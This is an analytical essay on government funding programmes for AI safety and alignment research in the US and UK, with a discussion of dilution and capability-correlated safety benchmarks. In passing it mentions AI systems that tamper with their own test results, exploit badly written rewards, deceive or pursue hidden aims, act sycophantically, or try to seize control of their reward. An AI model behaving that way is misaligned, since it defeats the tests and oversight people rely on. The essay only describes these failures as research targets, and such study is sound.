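Researchers had 88 days before the first deadline. The NSF held a webinar for them on April 5, as the Computing Community Consortium announced. As with the NSF's core programs, alignment researchers at companies or abroad could not apply. Each person could join only one proposal per deadline.

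The stated aim was to design systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence". The NSF argued that a fixed set of test questions gives limited assurance, because a system may later meet conditions that nobody tested. It wanted tests under realistic but pessimistic conditions, monitoring after release, and in some cases methods for reverse-engineering what a model had learned. Every proposal needed four labeled sections, and the NSF would return any that lacked one without review:

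- Components: the learned parts of the system, and why they suit it.
- Rationale: what safety means for the whole system, in plain language but precisely enough to prove or test, and why it is critical.
- Safety plan: the assumptions about the environment, and a technique for measuring how safe the system is under them.
- Validation: a plan to check that technique through simulations, prototypes and real systems. Larger projects had to include experiments on a real system.

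Like the proofs that Russell and colleagues described, this format suited research on false assumptions better than research on wrong requirements, since applicants had to write down the requirements before they began. But the NSF's demand was less restrictive because it accepted evidence from experiments as well as proofs. For the system that repairs software and can also edit its own test results, an applicant could define safety as tampering in fewer than one task in a thousand, plant opportunities to tamper, and count how often the system used them. Nobody could yet define and measure "does not manipulate people" in this way.

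The NSF also ruled out four kinds of work, including projects that applied existing methods without considering safety and projects that studied learning systems without also studying their safety. Another exclusion covered work that improved safety mainly by raising ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. A better program for reading medical scans makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but a project that only raised its test score did not qualify. This clause was meant to keep researchers from relabeling ordinary performance work as safety research. It did not exclude everything that speeds up AI progress, though some safety researchers read it that way. A tool for inspecting neural networks would qualify even if engineers could also use it to build stronger models.

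The fourth exclusion was research on defending systems against adversaries. The NSF gave no reason in the call, but Littman mentioned that the agency had other programs for problems in AI and computer security.

| Alignment topic | Fit | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Good | The NSF named "competently achieving unintended objectives" as a failure to prevent |
| Interpretability that looks for hidden faults | Good | The NSF asked for ways to find behavior that outside testing would miss |
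| Goals that change in new conditions | Good | Safe generalization to unseen domains was on its list of safety properties |
| Value learning | Uncertain | Applicants had to define safety precisely, but this research tries to find out what people want |
| Oversight of systems that outperform people | Weak | Reliability under human error was on the list, but applicants would have trouble proving success |
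| Theory about far more capable systems | Weak | Methods had to apply to state-of-the-art systems and pass practical tests |
| Triggers planted by an attacker | None | The NSF excluded security against adversaries |

The call was therefore more open to alignment research than the trustworthy-AI programs before it, though it does not use the word "alignment" or mention ChatGPT, language models or generative AI. The closest it comes is a phrase about learning systems that people later apply in many domains, and the NSF's examples include healthcare, criminal justice and finance. When the NSF announced the first awards, it described the program as covering generative AI and mentioned ChatGPT. ChatGPT seems to have affected how the NSF presented the program more than what the NSF asked for.

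### Britain's taskforce changes its purpose

The British government had also raised alignment before ChatGPT, saying in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took seriously the long-term risk of general AI that is not aligned with human aims. No dedicated research program followed in the next 18 months, much as in the United States after the 2016 plan.

The taskforce of 2023 was at first mainly meant to develop AI in Britain and spread its use. The government announced it in an update to its foreign and defense policy. When the £100 million followed six weeks later, ministers said they wanted a "sovereign" British capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and wanted public services to use them. They promised that the models would be safe and reliable, but they treated safety largely as a condition for adoption, as UKRI's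 programs had. They cited as an example Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce, a small expert team with direct access to the prime minister.

The emphasis moved toward safety in May and June. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Six days later, Hendrycks's center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of the same three companies.

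Within three weeks of that statement, the government had announced the summit and appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the *Financial Times* in April about a race to build "God-like AI". In his first progress report, in September, he wrote that the department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. By then the government had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose main work was evaluating risks.

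Sunak gave his reasons in a speech on October 26, when he said that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The dangers he listed included weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and the possibility that people could lose control of AI altogether. He called the last very unlikely and said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it, but he also quoted the extinction statement. He boasted that Britain was putting more money into AI safety than any other country. At Bletchley a week later, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

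The taskforce hired its own researchers and contracted with outside organizations instead of issuing a call for proposals, so it did not need UKRI's committees or peer review. This helps explain how the government went from having no safety program in February to having an institute by November. The institute announced its first grants program for outside researchers in May 2024, 15 months after the NSF's call.

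### Four possible triggers

| Possible trigger | NSF call, February 2023 | British £100 million, April 2023 | British move toward safety, from May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jump in capabilities | ChatGPT came too late to start the talks | ChatGPT came first | ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came first |
| Public statements by scientists | Those of 2023 came too late | The open letter came after the taskforce but before the money | The extinction statement came after Sunak's meeting but before the summit announcement |
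| Private co-funding | A quarter of the budget | None | None |
| Political competition | No sign of it | A stated aim | A stated aim |

Private co-funding is the best-supported trigger for the American call. The NSF had known about AI safety since at least 2015 and had spent far more on other AI subjects, so a lack of awareness or money doesn't explain the delay. The new element in 2022 was a partner that wanted this subject funded and would pay part of the cost, as Amazon had done for fairness in 2019. The money may not have been necessary, though. An NSF official who already wanted a safety program may have asked Open Philanthropy to join, in which case the official's interest came first and the $5 million helped get the program approved.

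Progress in AI before ChatGPT could also have contributed. The NSF opened the call by noting that AI systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities". GPT-3 had been out for more than a year and a half when the talks began, and researchers at the NSF would have known about it. This explanation is hard to test because capabilities rose throughout the period, so any start date would have followed some advance. ChatGPT may have hurried the last approvals, but it came too late to have started the process.

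In Britain, ChatGPT seems to have been nearly necessary for the first dedicated calls. The government had mentioned misaligned AI in 2021 without visibly acting on it, but it announced a taskforce on this type of model within four months of ChatGPT's release. GPT-4 came out the day after that announcement, so it could have influenced only the later steps. Competition determined the form of the response. Britain began by trying to build up its own supply of the technology, which it would not have done if it had only feared it, and Sunak told a London technology conference in June that he wanted the country to be the home of global AI safety regulation.

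Public warnings probably helped turn the taskforce toward safety, but the extinction statement was not the start. Sunak had discussed existential threats with the companies six days before it. By then the open letter had been public for two months, and Hinton had left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers. These events were too close together to tell from the dates how much influence came from the scientists and how much from the company heads, who spoke with the prime minister privately and also signed the extinction statement.

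No donor shared the cost of the British taskforce, so the government didn't need co-funding to act. Philanthropy still played an indirect part. Berger reports that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grantees contributed to the summit, and the center behind the extinction statement was one of those grantees. But Open Philanthropy was reporting on its own success, and the summit might have happened without them.

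Private records could settle more of this than public ones. Drafts of the NSF's call from before and after November 2022 would show whether ChatGPT's release changed it, and the first letters between the agency and Open Philanthropy would show who approached whom. For Britain, it would help to see the advice that officials gave Sunak between the £100 million announcement in April and the summit announcement in June.

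## What the dedicated programs paid for

On October 31, 2023, eight months after publishing its call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or just under $1 million each. The table sorts the projects by main subject, based on the NSF's short summaries.

| Subject | Universities | Planned work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control and verification | Princeton | A supervisor that watches a self-driving car or home robot and intervenes when necessary |
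| Control and verification | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Power systems that stay safe in rare events |
| Control and verification | Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles |
| Control and verification | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Linking a system's original design to safety monitoring in use |
| Control and verification | Virginia | Rare but realistic traffic scenarios that expose faults in self-driving software |
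| Control and verification | Nebraska, Augusta | Safety assessment of whole autonomous systems |
| Reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Learning the range of possible rewards, not only the average |
| Reinforcement learning | Pennsylvania | Learning with mathematical and tested safety guarantees |
| Unfamiliar data | Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting inputs unlike those in training |
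| Generative models | Harvard | Checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT |
| Generative models | UCLA, Illinois | Assessing and enforcing safety limits on what a model generates |

### A safety call that mostly bought control theory

Six of the 11 projects are about keeping a machine within stated limits and checking that it stays there. Most of them would have fit into DARPA's 2018 Assured Autonomy program. Nikolai Matni's project at Pennsylvania, for example, tries to identify the data that would teach a robot the most about safety, which he calls "safety rich data". He gave the GRASP Lab the example of a four-legged robot that spends most of its time walking on flat ground. The Nebraska and Augusta team planned to test its methods on small-scale self-driving cars, according to NSF's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*.

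The NSF had asked for research on reverse-engineering models and on systems that competently pursue unintended objectives. But none of the projects it funded was mainly about interpretability, and no project summary mentions a system exploiting a badly written reward. Only two projects were plainly close to alignment. The Harvard team wanted theoretical assurances that AI systems "will not stray from their intended behavior", in both the near and the long term. The UCLA and Illinois team listed alignment with human values among its aims. If those two projects were of average size, they received about $2 million over three or four years, which works out to less than 0.1 percent of the NSF's AI spending per year.

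It is hard to say why the awards leaned so far toward control theory. Michael Littman told Federal News Network that the agency had received "some really fantastic proposals", but the number of proposals does not seem to be public. Alignment researchers may not have applied, or reviewers may have preferred other proposals. The rules also gave control engineers an advantage, because larger projects had to include experiments on a real system and many of them already had robots.

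The second round looks similar, though only two of its awards are easy to identify. Both began in October 2024 and run for three years. One funds a Purdue project on finding and repairing faults in autonomous vehicles that come close to collisions, according to CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled machinery. The other gave Georgia Tech $400,000 to combine two kinds of learning using control theory and formal methods, according to the university's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*.

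The grantees noticed the imbalance. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of their February 2025 workshop, explains that the organizers invited researchers in machine-learning theory and language processing to bring in other perspectives. Participants sorted definitions of safety into three groups: staying within safe states, withstanding adversaries, and being safe and understandable to the people involved. None of these is mainly about alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the goal its designers intended, even though the workshop had money from a donor worried about advanced AI.

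### Why the NSF's call ended

The NSF now lists the program as archived, without giving a reason or naming a successor. It evidently let the program run as planned and did not renew it, rather than cancelling it. The call covered only fiscal 2023 and 2024, and an NSF listing set the archive date for February 15, 2024, 30 days after the last deadline.

Lack of money does not explain that choice well. NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's AI investments at over $700 million a year, so another $10 million round would have used about 1.4 percent of that, or less if a donor had contributed. The agency reported a smaller workforce in December 2025, but that was almost two years after the last deadline.

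(The page is called "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of September 29, 2026, directed agencies to use that term, and the NSF now applies it to AI research in general. A keyword search for it in future NSF documents will be nearly useless for finding alignment research.)

Other federal programs covered parts of the subject after January 2024. DARPA published its call for *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024) in June 2024 and gave applicants ten weeks to submit full proposals. Drexel Magazine's *Guardrails for AI Technology* describes a pilot by the NSF and the Department of Energy whose goals included testing AI systems and making them easier to interpret and less vulnerable to attack. The description matches the first projects of the NAIRR computing pilot.

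### AI Forge

The closest successor to the NSF's call came from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. As DARPA (2026) quotes it, the plan called for a program "led by DARPA", with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. AI control means limiting what a system can do, so that people stay safe even if its goals are wrong. The 2016 research plan had put no agency in charge of long-term safety. The 2025 plan did name a leader, and the agencies launched a program, AI Forge, in less than a year. That may not be the only reason for the quick launch, since AI had also become far more important to the government by then.

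DARPA and its partners began with a workshop in January 2026 for eight leading AI companies and AI officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. On June 1, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced the result, a list of 15 research challenges that the program plans to revise every six months. Part of the work on control is meant to prepare for "future, more capable AI systems", unusually direct language for an American research program. *AI Forge* reports that nearly 130 responses arrived within about three weeks.

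The second list was closer to alignment. *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, published by GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website, describes the list's nine challenges. One is to verify scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise. This is a form of scalable oversight, one of the four topics Bostrom proposed in 2016. Other challenges are to check that a system remains steerable when its objectives change, and to control AI systems that conduct research on their own.

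### Britain pays for alignment by name

Britain's first program for outside researchers funded work on systemic safety rather than alignment. The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, awarded 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants of up to £200,000 each, worth about £4 million in total. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) describes the subject as what happens when AI becomes part of health services, energy grids and other systems that society depends on. The total was less than half the £8.5 million ministers had announced in May 2024, though the institute planned more rounds with larger awards.

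The Alignment Project followed on July 30, 2025, with over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the project would offer grants, computing power and venture capital for companies with commercial solutions. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged each one on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability, then invited 101 teams to submit full applications. They helped those teams improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60, about 7 percent of the original applications.

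The institute highlighted three winners to show the range:

- **Scientist AI.** LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims.
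- **Economics of incentives.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are studying rules and incentives for AI systems. One question is how to use the fact that developers, unlike employers, can decide what an agent remembers and forgets.
- **Predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training away from solutions that only look aligned.

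The first two would have been hard to place in the earlier public programs. An economist had little reason to answer a call on robust image classifiers, and LawZero's concern with hidden aims matched none of the three main challenges of the EU's ELSA network. The Stanford project is less clear, because its team will also test whether a change to the model makes training faster, which any AI company would want. A better training method could advance capabilities whether or not it helps with alignment, though that does not make the safety purpose insincere.

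The Alignment Project's awards seem much closer to alignment than the NSF's, presumably partly because its call named the subject. But the British call also came more than two years later, when far more researchers were interested, and it was open to people in other countries and disciplines, so the comparison doesn't show how much naming the subject helped.

By February 20, 2026, when the institute announced the awards, total funding had grown to £27 million, or about $36 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and close to the quarter of the NSF program that Open Philanthropy funded. It is unclear how much of the £27 million went to the first round. The February announcements describe it as the money available, with a second round to come, but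 UK AISI later reported awarding over £27 million in the first round alone. If so, the average grant was about £450,000, slightly more than a typical NSF computing award.

Other governments contributed to the same fund. Canada's AI Safety Institute was a partner from the start, and Australia's joined in February 2026. Both countries also have their own safety budgets. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, is another partner. It separately runs Safeguarded AI, a program that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave.

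### Which obstacles the designs removed

The table compares the three largest competitions described here. The rules for AI Forge come from GovSignals' *About AI Forge*.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects | The NSF, advised by outside reviewers | AISI staff, expert reviewers and a moderation board | A governing council, after teams pitch in person or online |
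| Who can apply | US universities and research nonprofits | Researchers in many disciplines and countries | US universities and military academies |
| Grant size | Up to $0.8 million or $1.5 million | Up to £1 million, sometimes more | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle |
| Computing | Not supplied | Cloud credits from Amazon; computing from Anthropic | Cloud and model credits, estimated separately from the main budget |
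| Call to award | Eight months | Just under seven months | No active projects in late August 2026, 12 weeks after launch |
| Private partners | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon, charities and investors | Eight AI companies helped define the challenges |

The NSF's program removed one obstacle, the lack of a call for proposals. It kept the usual eligibility rules and still required full proposals. Review took about as long as usual, with the first awards coming five months after the deadline, within the agency's normal six-month target.

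The Alignment Project removed more of them. Nonprofits and researchers outside Britain could win, and Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that Amazon's credits for experiments were free. The short first stage also saved applicants a great deal of work. Suppose that a first application took 10 hours and a full one 171, the figures used earlier for NSF-style proposals:

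two stages: (800 × 10 + 101 × 171) / 60 ≈ 420 hours per award

one stage: (800 × 171) / 60 = 2,280 hours per award

The real hours are unknown, but with so many applicants the saving must have been considerable.

AI Forge solves the computing problem but adds new restrictions. Each university may submit only one five-page abstract per cycle, so an alignment researcher must first compete with colleagues for the slot. Lead researchers must spend at least a fifth of their time on the project and must be US citizens or permanent residents, which excludes professors on temporary work visas. Awards last 12 months, which is long enough for many experiments on current models but too short to support a doctoral student through a degree. A rejected team can try again in about six months if its idea fits the new challenges.

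Limited access to closed models may still be a problem for interpretability research under both newer programs, if the credits only let researchers query the models.

Company involvement also has a drawback. AI companies know which problems arise in their strongest systems, but they have an interest in which faults outsiders investigate. The NSF barred its donors' employees from all proposals. In the Alignment Project, however, Bengio sits on the advisory board and his nonprofit won a grant. The institute does not list that board among those who chose the winners, and such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small.

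### Results so far

Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of any of these programs. In its call for proposals, the NSF said its program would be a success if developers of future systems could explain informally why a system was safe to use in unpredictable environments, then back the explanation with rigorous evidence. The program had not met that standard by 2025. At the grantees' workshop, participants reported that formal verification still had serious trouble with large systems and often could not handle properties that depend on meaning. They called the main questions of safe design "yet unsolved". The workshop took place only 16 months after the first awards, and the second-round projects run until September 2027.

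The British grants are too recent to judge by their research. AI Forge had 129 participating institutions in late August 2026, but no published outcomes.

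## Whether earlier public funding would have helped or diluted the field

Suppose the NSF had opened a call dedicated to AI safety in 2017, a few months after the federal plan named the subject, and had funded it at $10 million a year through 2022. The $60 million total would have been small for the agency but large for the field, since all explicit AI safety work in 2016 cost $6.56 million. Whether the money would have done much good is disputed. Some of the safety researchers who opposed the 2022 campaign for an NSF topic expected the agency to fund the wrong work. They worried about dilution, in which a field grows through work that carries its name but does not address its central problems.

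### How many researchers $60 million could train

Assume that a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, including tuition and university overhead, that a doctorate takes five years, and that all the money goes to students:

students at any time = $10 million / $100,000 = 100

doctorates over six years = 100 × 6 / 5 = 120

An extra 120 people with doctorates would have been a large addition to the field, which by one estimate had about 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers in 2022, but fewer than 120 would have finished by then. Even if the first 100 students had all started in 2017, the second group would have been in its first year in 2022. The NSF also spreads each year's budget over grants of about three years, so the first $10 million would have supported about 33 students. On that schedule, 33 would have graduated by the end of 2022 and 67 by the end of 2023.

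Some of them would also have worked on something other than alignment, entered the field anyway, or left it after graduating. The table discounts the 120 doctorates for these three reasons.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorates that are really about alignment | 18% | 35% | 70% |
| Of those, students who would not have entered the field anyway | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Of those, graduates who stay in the field | 40% | 50% | 70% |
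| Researchers added | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The 18 percent is the share of the NSF's first 2023 awards that were plainly close to alignment (two of 11). The 35 percent is the share of FLI's 2015 projects that Open Philanthropy clearly valued (13 of 37). It is a generous figure, because not all of those projects were about alignment. The other figures are guesses. The result is equal to between 2 and 16 percent of the field's 300 researchers in 2022, which would have been useful but would not have transformed the field.

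The table leaves out the professors the grants would have supported. At the award sizes the NSF used in 2023, the call would have funded about nine projects a year, or 54 in six years. Even if many professors had won twice, the NSF could have drawn on a few dozen funded professors as reviewers by 2023, and some would have been teaching courses on the subject.

### The case for starting early

Karnofsky made the strongest case for early funding in 2016, though he was writing about private philanthropy rather than the NSF. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Because research fields grow slowly, he considered that timeline urgent. Even if the first projects proved useless, they would still have increased the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks.

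Karnofsky once believed that AI methods would change too much for early technical work to matter. He changed his mind partly because conversations about open problems convinced him that some were ready for study, such as how to design a system that does not try to take control of its own reward.

In 2023 the British taskforce had money, but its department had almost no AI researchers, which supports his point about people. An American program begun in 2017 would have produced few doctorates by then, but its senior students and their professors could have advised officials and reviewed proposals.

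Public grants would also have made researchers less dependent on a few donors. A group with an NSF award would have been better able to withstand the collapse of the FTX fund in 2022. The argument that grants would have made the field more independent of AI companies is weaker, since the companies could have hired the students those grants trained. Graduates who joined company safety teams would still have worked on the problem, but no longer as independent critics.

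Karnofsky's argument also applies only partly to the NSF. He wanted funders to support groups for their leadership and mission, without requiring immediate plans for impact. An NSF panel judges the plan for a specific project, and applicants can't count on renewal.

He also warned that promoting a line of research without the support of leading AI researchers could backfire, because their colleagues might take the subject less seriously. To gauge that support, he and his colleagues asked for 35 conversations, seeking out skeptics in particular, and got 25. They met fewer strong skeptics than expected, but a few prominent researchers they thought might be highly skeptical declined to talk. Most who did talk had not spent much time on the question. If they were typical, an NSF panel in 2017 might have been fairly friendly to alignment proposals but struggled to tell good ones from bad.

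### When dilution is waste and when it is harm

When a control engineer wins a safety grant by renaming an existing project, the grant wastes money that could have gone to alignment. But the engineer would have done the project anyway, and alignment researchers are no worse off than if the funding call had never existed. Dilution does harm only if it changes what others do, for instance by setting a standard that better proposals then fail to meet.

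The organizers of the 2026 appeal for more government applications feared this kind of harm. They expected well-connected groups to win the first grants with projects such as testing AI for bias or teaching people about misuse, which would make later alignment proposals look strange. Their argument supports an early call if alignment researchers can win some of the first grants. In 2017, the NSF's eligibility rules would have made it hard for many alignment researchers to do so.

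Earlier public funding for safety research might also have sped up AI in general. The best example is learning from human preferences, a method that safety researchers wanted and that also made GPT-3 a better product. An NSF call for proposals on value learning might have led to the method sooner. But companies were already developing it in 2017, so the acceleration would probably have been slight.

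### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder that wants new alignment work, rather than old work under a new name, has to persuade researchers to change subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured the cost of doing this in medical research. The NIH issues calls for research on particular topics, with money set aside for them. Myers used software to compare the text of each call with the earlier publications of about 140,000 scientists, producing more than 20 million scientist-call pairs. On average, a scientist had about a one in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call.

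In simplified form, the model was:

chance of applying = a × similarity + b × budget + c × expected rivals + other factors

The term for rivals is necessary because a large budget attracts competitors, which makes the budget look less appealing than it is. The ratio of a to b then measures how much extra money is needed to make up for a topic further from the scientist's own work.

Moving a scientist's topic by one standard deviation required a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier version, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year and calls the change in direction "qualitatively small". Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, gives the example of a researcher who has to switch from testing a vaccine for one virus to testing one for another virus in the same animal. Similarity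 affected who applied far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

A typical computing award is worth about $167,000 a year. The NSF's 2023 call offered smaller grants of up to $267,000 a year and larger ones of up to $375,000, or 1.6 and 2.2 times as much, which is well short of four times. Going by Myers's figures, grants of that size would mainly attract people whose work already fit the call, and most of the winners did come from control theory and formal verification. A 2017 call with the same wording and award sizes would probably have had similar winners.

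Getting researchers to switch topics may take less money in computer science. Myers notes that one piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a machine-learning researcher can use the same computers for a new topic. Many AI researchers took up neural networks after 2012 without a grant for switching. New doctoral students should cost even less to attract because they have no earlier research to abandon, although they usually work on something their adviser understands.

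Myers's other results are more favorable to dedicated calls. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2023) reports that winners' changes of direction lasted, and that the calls led to at least as many publications as ordinary grants did. Dinerstein, describing the 2018 version, wrote that many winners went back to their old interests when the money ran out, but Myers's later summary is more reliable. The published article concludes that the extra productivity of the scientists who pursue these grants may more than offset the cost of redirecting them.

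NIH also used such calls to address the kind of problem alignment had. A former director of its mental health institute said their purposes included opening up neglected fields and supporting "high-risk science that may suffer in peer review of unsolicited applications".

If winners keep to their new direction, who wins first matters a great deal. Myers cites research finding that when a leading scientist dies unexpectedly, researchers from neighboring fields move in, which suggests that established leaders can keep outsiders away. The winners of 2017 would have become the senior reviewers of 2023, which could have helped or hurt the field.

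### What happened to nanotechnology

People who worry about dilution often point to nanotechnology. Eric Drexler, who much later wrote the report on AI services that the ERC helped fund, made the word famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it to mean tiny machines that would build products by placing molecules precisely. In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and federal spending on the subject rose from about $270 million that year to $464 million the next. The NSF received the largest share.

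The initiative covered research on nearly anything roughly 1 to 100 nanometers in size. Much of chemistry and materials science already worked at that scale, so researchers could qualify without sharing Drexler's aim. David Berube, a scholar of science communication, argued in a 2006 book that much of what people sold as nanotechnology was ordinary materials science under a new name.

Drexler's own program got almost nothing. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist and a prominent supporter of the initiative, argued that Drexler's machines were impossible and that talk of them running out of control was frightening the public. In its 2003 nanotechnology law, Congress asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, rather than of the machines Drexler had proposed. Drexler and his supporters complained that officials had raised the money by using his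 vision, which they then excluded.

AI safety is similar. "Trustworthy AI" is also a broad label that fits many existing projects, and mainstream scientists found the founders' most dramatic scenario embarrassing. In both cases, officials could point to more immediate problems where research had obvious uses.

But unlike Drexler, alignment researchers had wealthy donors of their own. Open Philanthropy alone committed £13.3 million to FHI in 2018, more than the imagined NSF call would have provided in a year, so MIRI and FHI could have continued their work however the NSF defined AI safety. The 2001 nanotechnology budget was also 46 times the size of the call. And a student with a laptop could show a program exploiting a badly written reward, which gave alignment a foothold in ordinary computer science that Drexler's machines never had in chemistry.

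Nobody knows how much science lost by ignoring Drexler. If Smalley was right, excluding Drexler's program saved money. The National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what the manufacturing systems Drexler proposed could do. It favored funding researchers who could link the long-term vision to experiments. Nanotechnology is therefore good evidence that public money can change what a field's name means, but it gives little reason to think the change is always a loss.

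### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Dilution can also happen when everyone is sincere, if the tests researchers use to show progress on safety measure something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked for this in language models. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, means presenting capability gains as safety gains.

The team first gave each model a capability score. They converted its results on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to a common scale, then combined them using the weighting on which models differed most. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis, this score captured 71 percent of the variation across the 12 tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100 percent means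 the reverse order. They scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (a test used in research on oversight) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
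| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 29% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safety training | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less ruthlessly in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, so a company could raise them just by training a larger model. On some others, such as those for sycophancy, more capable models did worse.

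Ren and colleagues argue that grant applications are one cause of safetywashing, because researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when a funder is paying for safety. The argument is plausible, but they did not study any grants to test it.

The study does not show that half of safety research is worthless. A correlation across many models is weak evidence of whether a new method makes one particular model safer, which researchers can test by holding the model fixed. Ren and colleagues reply that others tend to ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. MT-Bench is also a poor measure of alignment in the sense used here, because it tests whether people like a model's answers, and a system with the wrong goal could score very well.

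Most of the authors worked at Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, which favors some of the research areas that came out well. But Hendrycks also helped create ETHICS, which came out badly, so the results don't look tailored to suit the center.

The models and most of the benchmarks are too recent to show directly what a 2017 funding call would have achieved, but the image recognition results offer closer evidence. Scores on ImageNet-A, a benchmark of natural photographs that are hard to classify, had a 98 percent correlation with ordinary accuracy. For an attack that makes small, deliberate changes to an image, the correlation was −42 percent. Research on either problem is called robustness, and a panel in 2017 could easily have treated both kinds as equally good safety work. Better classifiers later handled much of the first problem without any special effort, but not the second.

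Sometimes a small change in the measurement is enough. Calibration means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, combines two things:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

The refinement component of the Brier score shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, even if the model's confidence is no better calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy in language models, compared with 20 percent for a measure based on calibration error alone. A funder that asked for the calibration measure would have paid for research on calibration, while one that accepted the Brier score might have paid mostly for accuracy.

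### What would have decided the outcome

The amount of relabeling would have depended mostly on the wording of the call. The NSF's 2023 rule against projects that mainly raised ordinary performance is close to what Ren and colleagues recommend, but it brought in little alignment research because control theory projects also met it. Naming specific problems, such as reward hacking and value learning, would have further narrowed the range of eligible projects. In the low case of the first table, raising the share of alignment doctorates from 18 to 70 percent increases the number of researchers added from five to about 20.

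Naming problems works only if reviewers can recognize good work on them, as Dario Amodei did for four of the winners in FLI's 2015 competition. The NSF's rules on who may lead a project don't apply to reviewers, so it could have appointed similar people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford to a 2017 panel even though they could not have applied themselves. However, conflicts of interest would have been common in such a small field.

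Only some safety problems were ready for experiments in 2017. A student could study reward hacking in simulated worlds, train a system to learn people's preferences from comparisons, or look for recognizable concepts inside an image classifier, and all three kinds of work were still useful in 2023. Suitable models for studying deception, or the oversight of a system that writes better than its overseer, did not exist until about 2020. A doctorate on either subject begun in 2017 would have been mostly theory, some of it about designs that nobody went on to build.

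An early call limited to the first group of problems, with a few alignment specialists on its panels, would probably have helped the field modestly. A call for "safe and robust AI" with ordinary panels would more likely have wasted most of its money than done serious harm, because private donors were supporting alignment research separately. Either way, the NSF would have needed to rewrite the list of problems around 2020, when GPT-3 made new experiments possible. Program officers who had already run three rounds would have found that easier than those who wrote the first call in 2023.
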